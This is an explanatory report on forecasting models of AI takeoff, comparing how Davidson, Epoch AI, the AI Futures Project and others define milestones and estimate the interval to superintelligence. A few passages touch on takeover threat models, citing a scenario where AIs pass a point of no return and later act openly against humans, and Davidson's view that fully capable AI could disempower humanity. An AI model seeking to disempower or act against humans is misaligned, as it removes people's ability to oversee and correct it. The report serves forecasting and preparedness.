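# Forecasting models of AI takeoff: why there are few, and what a convincing one would need to show

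## What a takeoff model forecasts

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated starting level, usually the ability to automate some or all of AI research, to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff model uses equations and estimates to forecast how long that period would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), when no company was close to a takeoff. That has changed. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* largely because of that estimate.

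Timelines and intervals are easy to confuse. A timeline is a forecast of the date when a capability arrives, and an interval is the calendar time between the arrival of two capabilities. Two people may both expect AI to take over AI research in 2030, while one expects superintelligence the following spring and the other expects it in 2042. They agree on the timeline for the start but disagree about the interval. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) states that it gives only a timeline. Its model does not separate software engineering from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results, so the paper does not forecast what happens after AI has taken over the research.

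The interval matters because it is the time people have to respond once AI begins to do AI research on its own. In that time a company could find and repair faults in one generation of AI before that generation builds the next, and governments could write rules or negotiate a slowdown. Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expect AI to be capable of all AI research at some point in 2027. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If so, people could have only months to respond, and institutions rarely move that fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, warns that if AI on a par with human workers is only one to four years off, much of the preparation it recommends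 may come too late. A ten-year takeoff would leave more time. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that slow takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing, because people can deal with them later.

### The loop, and the words for its parts

An AI company improves its models by a fairly stable routine. Researchers think of a change to the training method, engineers write the code to try it and run the experiment on the company's chips, and the researchers use the result to decide what to try next. If AI takes over part of this work and does it faster, the next model comes sooner or is better, and it can take over a larger part. This feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each further gain takes more research than the last. If the research needed for each gain grows faster than AI's contribution,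 progress slows down even if AI does all the work.

To put numbers on the loop, modellers need a measure of progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy is based on effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much AI performance a company gets from a given amount of computing, and it rises when methods improve. In Davidson's illustration, one unit of computing spent on training with 2025 methods may be worth ten units with 2020 methods. A company that triples its chips and doubles its software efficiency has six times the effective compute. To forecast how long a takeoff will last, the modeller estimates how much more effective compute the end point needs than the starting point, and divides by the speed at which it accumulates.

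The scale depends on a separate measure of capability, because saying that a new method is worth ten times the old one requires comparing the two at equal capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and now display their results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They add that treating training compute as one number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

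Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI help than without it. An uplift of 2 means a month's work takes two weeks. Estimates for coding vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the August update, gave a median estimate of 2. Doubling an engineer's coding speed does not double the company's rate of progress, because experiments still need the same hours on the same chips. Lifland and colleagues, who interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup of Anthropic's overall progress, therefore stress that this is much more than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

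Time horizon instead measures the length of task an AI can handle. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* summarizes METR's definition: an AI with an R% time horizon of T succeeds on average R% of the time at tasks that take skilled humans a time T. So an AI with an 80% time horizon of four hours completes, on average, 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the horizon on METR's set of tasks.

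Most inputs to a takeoff model are uncertain, so forecasters give each one a range and use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from every range, runs the model, records how long the takeoff lasted, and repeats with new draws to produce a distribution of outcomes. The median of that distribution can differ from the result of running the model with the best guess for every input. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of about five years, but the median of his simulated runs was about three, partly because some draws made AI research much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

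### From what, to what

A forecast of a three-year takeoff is no use until the forecaster says which events mark its start and end. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between answers to questions that sound alike. Definitions do not explain every disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

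Bostrom defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Most people would put the end in the same place, but the start is a problem because AI does not reach human level at all tasks at once. It has long been far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and by the time it matches them at the last of these tasks, it will be well past human level at most. Measuring takeoff from that point would leave out a large part of the upheaval.

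Davidson started earlier because he thought the bigger disagreement was about the period between AI that falls short of humans but already has a huge impact and AI that matches them. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that the change would be profitable for organisations and that they could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing to run the AI in place of every human who does the task. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

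Davidson called the 20% threshold "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low, since a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could reach it, and 50% too high, since by then AI might already be transforming the economy. He also considered measuring takeoff from when world output grows 5% a year to when it grows 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could keep AI's effect on output small or late even if AI became enormously capable. Task shares avoid that problem, but he conceded that they are hard to measure.

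Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's starts. Davidson's median for his own interval was about three years, and his best guess for the step from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to superintelligence was under a year. His three years may therefore not conflict with another forecaster's estimate of one year from human level to superintelligence. The length of takeoff also depends on which tasks the model counts. When Davidson counted tasks across the whole economy, the median run took 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100%. When he counted only tasks in software and hardware research, it took 4.3 years. Research may take longer by this measure because it may be easier to automate, so that AI reaches the 20% mark earlier, while it is still weak and gives little help.

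The AI Futures Project chose a starting point inside the AI company and a chain of milestones leading away from it. The definitions are these, with wording taken mainly from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November update:

| Milestone | The AI has reached it when |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
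| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | the gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

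The chain suits the feedback loop because AC and SAR mark the points at which human labour drops out of coding and then out of research altogether, which is when one would expect the speed to change. It also lets a forecaster give a separate length for each part of the interval. The starting point matters when comparing the group's work over time, because *AI 2027* began its takeoff at a "superhuman coder", a higher bar than AC. An interval that starts at AC is therefore longer even if the forecast pace is the same.

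Readers of the April update criticized its definitions in the comments. One pointed out that no company will ever face the choice the AC test rests on, because giving up either its engineers or its AI would put it behind its rivals, and that nobody could therefore settle a dispute by looking at what companies do. The same reader could not tell where AC fell in the wide range between "laying off our engineers would be a catastrophe" and "we already let them go". Another suggested tracking a company's AI spending as a fraction of its payroll, which can be observed. A third complained that "virtually all" means nothing without a number, and compared it to a spaceship going "almost" at the speed of light, where 99% is far harder to reach than 98%. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the weaknesses in the AC test but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

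The vagueness affects the forecast. In that same exchange, Lifland explained that he and Kokotajlo share the definition of AC but disagreed about what it would look like on METR's scale. Kokotajlo thought an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough, while Lifland's median was 125 years. Switching from one figure to the other moved the model's date for AC by 14 months. The objection to "virtually all" has a better answer, because the group's model uses a more detailed definition of TED-AI that includes a number. If that AI were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

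ASI is harder to pin down, because its definition sets one gap in ability at twice another, and the result depends on the scale used. Suppose the median professional finishes a task in six hours and the best human in two. The gap is four hours, and a superintelligence ahead of the best human by twice that gap would have to finish in minus six hours, which is impossible. On a multiplying scale, the best human is three times as fast as the median, and doubling the gap makes the superintelligence nine times as fast as the best human, so it finishes in about 13 minutes. Both are fair readings of "twice the gap". Most cognitive work, such as writing a legal brief or choosing a research direction, has no agreed scale. The baseline is also uncertain. The written definition refers to the median professional, but in the interview Lifland said the median human, who is further below the best, and that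 raises the level of ability required for ASI.

The group's model handles this by placing AI on the spread of human ability. For research taste, it assumes a top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median one, and since August Lifland has estimated that researcher's taste at 4 times the median's. An AI that leads the top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher leads the median would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If taste keeps multiplying at the same rate and we ignore the model's upper limit, such an AI has 64 times the median researcher's taste, or 51 times with the 3.7 that Lifland used before August. No human has ever been 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so the extrapolation can't be checked against anyone. ASI is probably best treated as a conventional endpoint for measuring takeoff. An interval that ends at TED-AI is easier to check, since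 people could at least try the AI on the jobs.

Someone worried about losing control may want a different end point for takeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the first visible effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and open takeover by AI. These events can be years apart. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the point of no return comes at about the same time, but the AIs do not act openly against humans until 2030. A takeoff measured to open takeover would therefore include about two years in which humans could no longer change the outcome.

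### Why subtracting medians goes wrong

Forecasters often publish a median date for each milestone, and it is tempting to subtract one date from another to get the interval. Lifland warned against this in the AXRP interview. His median for AC was then 2032 and his median for TED-AI 2035, three years later. Yet his median for the time from AC to TED-AI was about 1.25 years. (The dates are out of date: in April 2026 he moved AC to mid-2030, and in November he and his colleagues moved everything forward again. The arithmetic still holds.)

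He explained that he was adding two distributions with long tails. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive in 1, 4 or 15 years, and the step from AC to TED-AI is equally likely to take half a year, 1 year or 6 years, regardless of when AC arrives. The median wait for AC is 4 years and the median step is 1 year. The nine equally likely total waits for TED-AI are 1.5, 2, 4.5, 5, 7, 10, 15.5, 16 and 21 years, with a median of 7. Subtracting the 4-year median for AC makes the step seem to take 3 years, although it has a two-in-three chance of taking a year or less. The few long outcomes raise the median of the sum without changing the median of the step.

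The size of the error depends on whether early starts go with quick takeoffs. If in the example the shortest wait always came with the shortest step, the middle with the middle and the longest with the longest, the totals would be 1.5, 5 and 21 years. The median would be 5, and subtraction would give the right answer. Davidson's simulation in the Open Philanthropy report links the two, since AI that is easier to build both arrives sooner and takes off faster. Real forecasts lie between full independence and a perfect match, so no rule of thumb will correct the subtraction. The forecaster has to measure the interval within each simulated run and take the median of those intervals.

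A takeoff forecast is more useful if it includes the slow tail as well as the median. In the interview, Lifland gave two years as his median time from AC to superintelligence and about ten years as his 80th percentile, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that it would take a decade or more. His median dates for the two milestones, 2032 and 2036, were four years apart, which matches neither his median duration nor his 80th percentile.

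### As fast as is technically feasible

A forecast of an interval also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do during it. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled this. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. In its August update, the group said its forecasts would from then on assume that things go as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts carry a similar condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Part of any difference between the group's forecasts from before and after August may therefore come from this change in assumption, and it would be hard to say how much.

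The group chose this condition because it considered such a forecast more informative than one that includes guesses about how much governments or companies might slow development. There is a good case for that. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show whether a given action would change it, and they ask for forecasts that answer conditional questions. An interval that assumes no deliberate slowdown can be compared with one from the same model run with, for example, less computing for the leading company. The difference is the forecast effect of the policy.

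These conditional figures are easy to misread as predictions of what will happen. Mowshowitz notes that timelines get longer if companies or governments decide to pace or pause development, and takeoff must also take longer if they slow down after it has begun. A forecaster who thinks a pause is likely should expect a longer takeoff than the group's numbers indicate, even if they agree with every parameter. Davidson's simulation had a different condition, unrelated to policy. He counted only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100, which removes some of the slowest cases and so shortens the tail.

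The AI Futures Project's two phrases are not quite exact. A chip shortage is clearly a technical limit and a treaty is a deliberate slowdown, but some cases are harder to classify. A company that holds back a finished model for two months of safety testing is slowing down on purpose, but perhaps not "substantially", though two months would be a sixth of the whole interval if it lasted a year.

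## The few models that exist and why there are not more

Only about five published models forecast how long a takeoff would last, and four of them come from Tom Davidson or the AI Futures Project. People have written far more about whether AI progress would speed up once AI did the research. The mathematician I. J. Good raised that question in 1965, when he predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Most of the work since does not estimate how long the explosion would take.

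### Arguments about the shape of takeoff

The best-known arguments are two essays. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a slow one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Slow" is relative. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map the debate, both men expected growth to become roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Christiano expected the economy to complete some doublings of about a year as growth accelerated. Yudkowsky expected no significant stage like this, because he thought AI's ability would jump around the human level. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the intelligence explosion but still expected an economy that doubled every few weeks or months.

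These are claims about the shape of growth. Someone who accepts Christiano's view can expect a year or so of visibly abnormal growth before things become extreme, but can't infer from it how long AI would take to get from one level of ability to another.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is part of a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk, which turned such arguments into a diagram. Each box holds a question, and the arrows show which answers affect which others. An intelligence explosion through software requires that improvements in intelligence not get steeply harder and that no ceiling on intelligence lie just above the human level. Further progress must also depend mainly on the intelligence already gained, rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. If all three conditions hold, the economy grows hyperbolically. Otherwise the project estimates a new steady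 growth rate, largely from the jumps in growth at the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Extrapolating from those jumps alone gives an economy that doubles every few days or weeks.

The output is therefore a speed of economic growth, with no date for superintelligence. Some of the boxes would also be hard to fill with numbers. One is for the number of breakthroughs remaining before human-level AI. "Few" means at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, and "huge number" means more than ten new paradigms and more than a hundred smaller breakthroughs. But the project had not settled what counts as a breakthrough, so nobody could say how long it takes to make one.

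### Conditions for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) asked the narrower question of whether progress would speed up or die out if AI did all the software research and the amount of computing stayed the same. Their answer depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, dropped the premise that AI already does all the research and asked how fast it would have to take the work over. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulated draws. This figure is the chance that an explosion happens at all, and it doesn't measure the explosion's length.

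It's worth seeing in detail why a condition of this sort doesn't lead to an interval, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes it unusually clear. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, works with a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. He measures AI capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so that each halving of the cost counts as an equal step. He then defines

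R = χa/σ

where a is how strongly a small gain in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction of that effect which survives the development process is χ. Some of it is lost when AI-generated work fails evaluation, cannot run safely or never makes it into the next system. The last term, σ, is how quickly research productivity falls as capability advances, because the remaining improvements are harder to make.

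Suppose a small gain in capability would raise later research productivity by 6%, but only half of that effect is realized, and the same gain makes further research 2% less productive. R is then 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. Each gain raises research productivity more than it lowers it, so small gains compound from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter of the effect were realized, R would be 0.75 and the gains would shrink with each cycle.

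How quickly improvements compound depends on the delay before an improvement produces a better AI researcher, which R does not include. In Burtsev's model, when research is fast relative to that delay, a small lead in capability grows at a rate of ln R divided by the delay. With R at 1.5, the lead doubles roughly every 20 months if the delay is a year, and about every five months if the delay is three months. Both cases satisfy the condition for an explosion equally well, but growth is four times as fast in the second.

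R also doesn't measure the ordinary pace of research. A company that buys more chips or hires more people makes faster progress, but in the simplest version of the model this doesn't change R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R has passed 1, and R could pass 1 at a company without anyone there noticing much for a while.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee that AI reaches superintelligence either. Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Under his assumption about how research gets harder, σ is 2 today, 4 at human level and 10 at superintelligence. To keep R above 1, the feedback that reaches later research would have to be two and a half times as strong at superintelligence as at human level. An explosion could easily begin and then fade before superintelligence, unless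 some new idea moved the limit.

Burtsev calls these placements illustrative and writes that he designed the experiments to compare mechanisms, not to forecast calendar dates. To get an interval from the experiments, someone would have to place real AI systems on the scale and estimate a, χ, σ and the delay from inside real companies. He points out that existing evaluations do not show how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research.

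He also extends the model to several companies that learn from one another. Each company can have an R below 1 while the industry's R is above 1, because one company's improvements make research more productive at the others, and some of the benefit comes back to it. Forecasts centred on a single leading company, like those of the AI Futures Project, could miss an explosion of this kind.

Another obstacle is that these papers often model growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reviews the recent mathematics. A common approach, he explains, starts with AI that can already do research as well as a person and lets it need less computation to run, so the same chips can run more and more AI workers. He calls this a labour explosion. It avoids the "extremely thorny"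 problem of measuring intelligence, but superintelligence is usually defined by ability, and a growing number of human-level workers does not obviously qualify. Ord thinks the models may serve as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. He writes that actually modelling an intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) comes closer to giving a date. It adds randomness to the feedback loop and derives a probability distribution for the finite time at which capability in the model becomes infinite. That time is still hard to use as the end of a takeoff, because modellers generally treat it as the point where such equations stop describing reality, and superintelligence would arrive at some unspecified time before it.

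### Models that give an interval

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which he presented in a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, was the first of the five. Its median estimate for the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was about three years. Davidson listed the model's limits in the report. He modelled software and computing as inputs to AI, but not data or the environments in which AI trains. He assumed that capability improves smoothly with research effort, and he ignored the delay between developing an AI and putting it to work. The model also could not forecast some of the things people most want to know, such as when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or deception.

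He corrected for some of this using his own judgment. Sudden jumps would shorten takeoff and delays would lengthen it, so he widened the range at both ends. In his simulation, the fastest tenth of takeoffs took under 0.8 years and the slowest tenth took over 12.5 years. In his own forecast, he changed those limits to 0.3 and 20 years. He based his estimate that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation on a much shorter argument, that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and human-level AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold.

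GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, builds on Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. It simulates the wider economy along with AI development, so income from AI can pay for more AI. It is usually cited for its result that, on median settings, AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2034. The AI Futures Project points out that both models keep running after full automation, but that their developers don't claim they model that period well.

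The forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), starts at about the point where those two become unreliable. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Its median dates are July 2027 for an AI that matches the best human researchers, November 2027 for one far beyond them, and April 2028 for superintelligence, 13 months after the start. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The *AI 2027* story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median.

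A range that wide reflects how little anyone knows about the later steps. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed them up. For the last step, from an AI far better than any human researcher to superintelligence, their median for unaided humans was 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

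Davidson returned to the subject in 2025 with a co-author, Houlden, this time starting from full automation of AI research. They estimated how much progress would fit into a year, giving about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would be compressed into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. To get the time from there to superintelligence, a reader has to decide how many years of ordinary progress separate the two. Superintelligence would probably arrive within a year if that gap is three years, but not if it is 15.

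The AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence and lets computing power grow along the way. At release, with Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 43% chance that it would take under three. Lifland's own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He chose higher figures mostly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. The August 2026 version still omits them.

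Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, made his corrections more mechanically. He gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to stand in for faster chip production. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case real research has sequential steps that the model leaves out. These limits apply to the step from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. They are reasonable guesses, but a reader who sees only the final distribution can't tell how much of it comes from the equations rather than from the limits.

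| Model | Start and end | Headline result | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023), from Open Philanthropy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, then 100% | Median 2.9 years; 80% of runs between 0.8 and 12.5 | Computing needed to train human-level AI with 2020 methods | Data, sudden jumps, deployment delays |
| GATE (2025), from Epoch AI | Same range of task automation | Full automation in 2034 on median settings, a date and not an interval | Training requirement, estimated in a similar way | A reliable account of the period after full automation |
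| *AI 2027* forecast (2025), by Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median about 1 year | Computing used for training | Growth in computing, including any that AI brings about |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Starts at full automation of AI research; no fixed end | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in under 1 | Computing | Growth in computing; research taste as a separate skill |
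| AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026), from the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Lifland's median 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 | Growth paths for computing and human staff, set in advance | AI's effect on chips and the wider economy; data as a separate input |

Averaging the headline column would be meaningless because the rows measure different things. The five rows are also not independent. Epoch AI staff wrote the code for Davidson's model before the group published GATE. Davidson thanks both Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on his report, and Lifland told AXRP that reviewing Davidson's model was among the most useful things he did when he was starting out. If the shared approach has a fault, most of the rows probably have it too.

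### Why there are not more

Programming time does not explain why there are so few models. Thomas Kwa at METR built and wrote up his model of AI research automation in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Adding research taste the way the AI Futures Model does would have taken him about six more hours. He assumed that the share of AI research done by AI approaches 100% but never reaches it. In most of his simulated runs, software efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035. Gains that large would plainly transform the world, but they don't show when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive. Kwa warns that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman research taste makes AI development far more efficient.

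Models that stop at full automation do so partly by choice and partly because they run out of scale. Until then, a modeller can measure progress by the share of human tasks that AI performs. Once AI performs them all, that share stays at 100% however capable AI becomes, so the modeller needs another measure. The AI Futures Project uses an extrapolated scale of human ability. Anyone who accepts that kind of extrapolation can build a takeoff model, but many careful people don't accept it, and more data on current AI may not change their minds.

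In 2023, Davidson had a different reason for ending his model at full automation. He thought a fast takeoff would most likely begin before then, and that by the time AI could do every cognitive task, it could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. Focusing on the earlier period made sense when, by his estimate, AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That reasoning is weaker now that full automation may be a year or two away, and Davidson's 2025 work with Houlden begins where his earlier model ended.

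The lack of a past takeoff to learn from is harder to overcome. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026, but he thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI automated so little of AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem across forecasts of advanced AI, where too few predictions can be checked yet to tell how well calibrated the forecasters are.

Population growth is another history of acceleration. Ord mentions the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over roughly the last million years, population grew faster the larger it already was, which is the same mathematical pattern as an intelligence explosion. But *The Singularity Has a Distribution* opens with a warning from this case, a prediction that population growth would reach infinity in November 2026. That month has passed, and the prediction was wrong. A curve can fit a very long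 record of acceleration without showing when the acceleration will end.

Part of this problem will ease, because AI now does a substantial share of the work in AI companies, and each year of data helps modellers estimate how much that speeds up research. But these data describe the approach to full automation. The first data on the period between full automation and superintelligence will come when takeoff is already under way. If that period lasts a year and a modeller needs six months of data to fit the curve, half the time the forecast was meant to provide will be gone.

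More data might not settle the matter. When Kokotajlo published his forecast in December 2025, he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds over the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values. He may have been somewhat too pessimistic about the evidence. In the AXRP interview, Lifland named the speed at which AI's research taste improves as the most important input to a fast explosion, and said that essentially nobody had studied it in public. By August 2026, P-Zero Research had preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, a fairly small change for the input he considered most important.

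The best evidence is still inside the AI companies. They know how much of their research AI does, how much computing power each experiment takes and how long a new model takes to reach the researchers who build the next one. Sarma and colleagues argue that companies may hesitate to share such figures because of competition and worries about regulators and their reputations. The figures they do publish are hard to combine because, as Tadepalli notes, each company reports different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research, and it is unclear whether any of them are the ones a modeller needs. A common reporting standard or a government-run exchange could fix much of this fairly quickly, but only if companies wanted one or a government insisted.

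A takeoff model also draws on fields whose members don't often read one another. The equations come mainly from growth economics, the facts about how research works come from machine learning, and the practice of assigning probabilities comes from forecasting. Tadepalli gives an example of how this can go wrong. The standard economic model counts research effort in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people in machine learning would believe that. Applied to copies of an AI, the same assumption implies that enough chips can make up for any shortfall in ability, so a forecast built on it could predict a takeoff that is much too fast.

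The gap between economics and computer science has also slowed the work. The economics-inspired models produce an intelligence explosion by calculating the size of a company's research workforce as its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its AI. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 had already used the same approach, in equations where AI workers speed up improvements in computer hardware. Their work remains little known. This obstacle looks temporary, because nothing about the subject prevents economists and computer scientists from working together and, judging by the newer papers, more of them are starting to.

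Incentives probably matter too, though the evidence for that is indirect. Forecasters build a reputation on questions that get answers, ideally within a few months. A forecast of the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence can't be scored until superintelligence exists, and by then few people will care about the scores. The AI Futures Project does grade *AI 2027*, and in August it found that progress was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, but it could grade only the run-up to takeoff. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would help a little. For instance, people could bet on the time between Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher and get an answer while it was still somewhat useful.

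*AI 2027* reached far more readers than its authors expected, but Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how little high-quality work others had built on it. He thought the title was one reason so many readers focused on the date. It is easier to argue about whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 than about how long the last steps will take, and the first question also fits in a headline.

### A growing field, mostly in one direction

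In October 2026, Tadepalli described a "still-too-small literature" that applies growth theory to AI progress. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo thought the AI Futures Model was the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines because takeoff was poorly understood and had received very little attention.

The literature has grown since. Tadepalli cites three papers from 2025 and three from 2026, and Ord writes of a "recent flurry" of economics-inspired work. Ord's review came out in August 2026, followed by *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) in September and by both Tadepalli's paper and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* in October. The September paper presents preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible and urges governments to prepare at the highest level. It defines such an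 explosion as one that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition describes what to prepare for and does not estimate how long the explosion would last.

Most of the new work is about when feedback would become self-sustaining, so Tadepalli's "still-too-small" may soon be out of date on that question. Kokotajlo's complaint is less dated for models of takeoff length, because the main additions there during 2026 have been revisions of his own group's model.

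The two lines of work could still be combined. Burtsev and Ord both conclude that the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop limits how explosive progress can be, and a model that produces an interval can include that time directly. The AI Futures Project took a step in this direction in August, when it began simulating the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better software. Its forecast takeoffs became somewhat slower, and very fast ones became less likely.

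## The feedback loop that sets the speed

Forecasters have two main ways of using the feedback loop to estimate how long takeoff would take. For the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a separate guess about each step, while most other models use an equation.

### Dividing human time by uplift

For each step, the two forecasters imagined a company that had the earlier AI but could not use it for research, kept the same staff, and got no more chips. They estimated how many years its staff would need to build the later AI, divided that by the uplift, and added up the times for all the steps.

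The first step is from the superhuman coder, which does the job of the best human coder but faster and in many copies, to an AI that does the best human researcher's job in the same way. They thought there was a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be that good at research, so the step would take no time. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack only some training on research tasks, which people could supply in about two years. In the remaining 60% of cases, either the training would need more computing than the company had or a scientific problem would have to be solved first, and they guessed about five years in either case. Their combined estimate for the cases with a delay was a median of four years, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10.

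The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that AI will speed up AI research 5-fold when the superhuman coder arrives and 25-fold when the superhuman researcher does. The first figure is much smaller than the roughly hundredfold speedup in coding because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next.

Four years of work at five times the speed takes 0.8 years, and at 25 times the speed it takes about two months. The answer lies in between because the uplift grows during the step. If it grows by the same percentage with every human-year of work, the calendar time is four years multiplied by the average of 1/uplift, which is about 0.1. That gives 0.4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3, a little lower mainly because the step took no time in 15% of the runs. The later steps work the same way:

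| Step | Human-only years (median) | Uplift, start to end | Calendar years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman researcher to one far better than any human | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| That researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

So 118 years of human work would take about nine months. But the forecast's median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the start, because the calendar time for the last step has an 80% range from about four days to more than a century, and such a long tail raises the median of the total.

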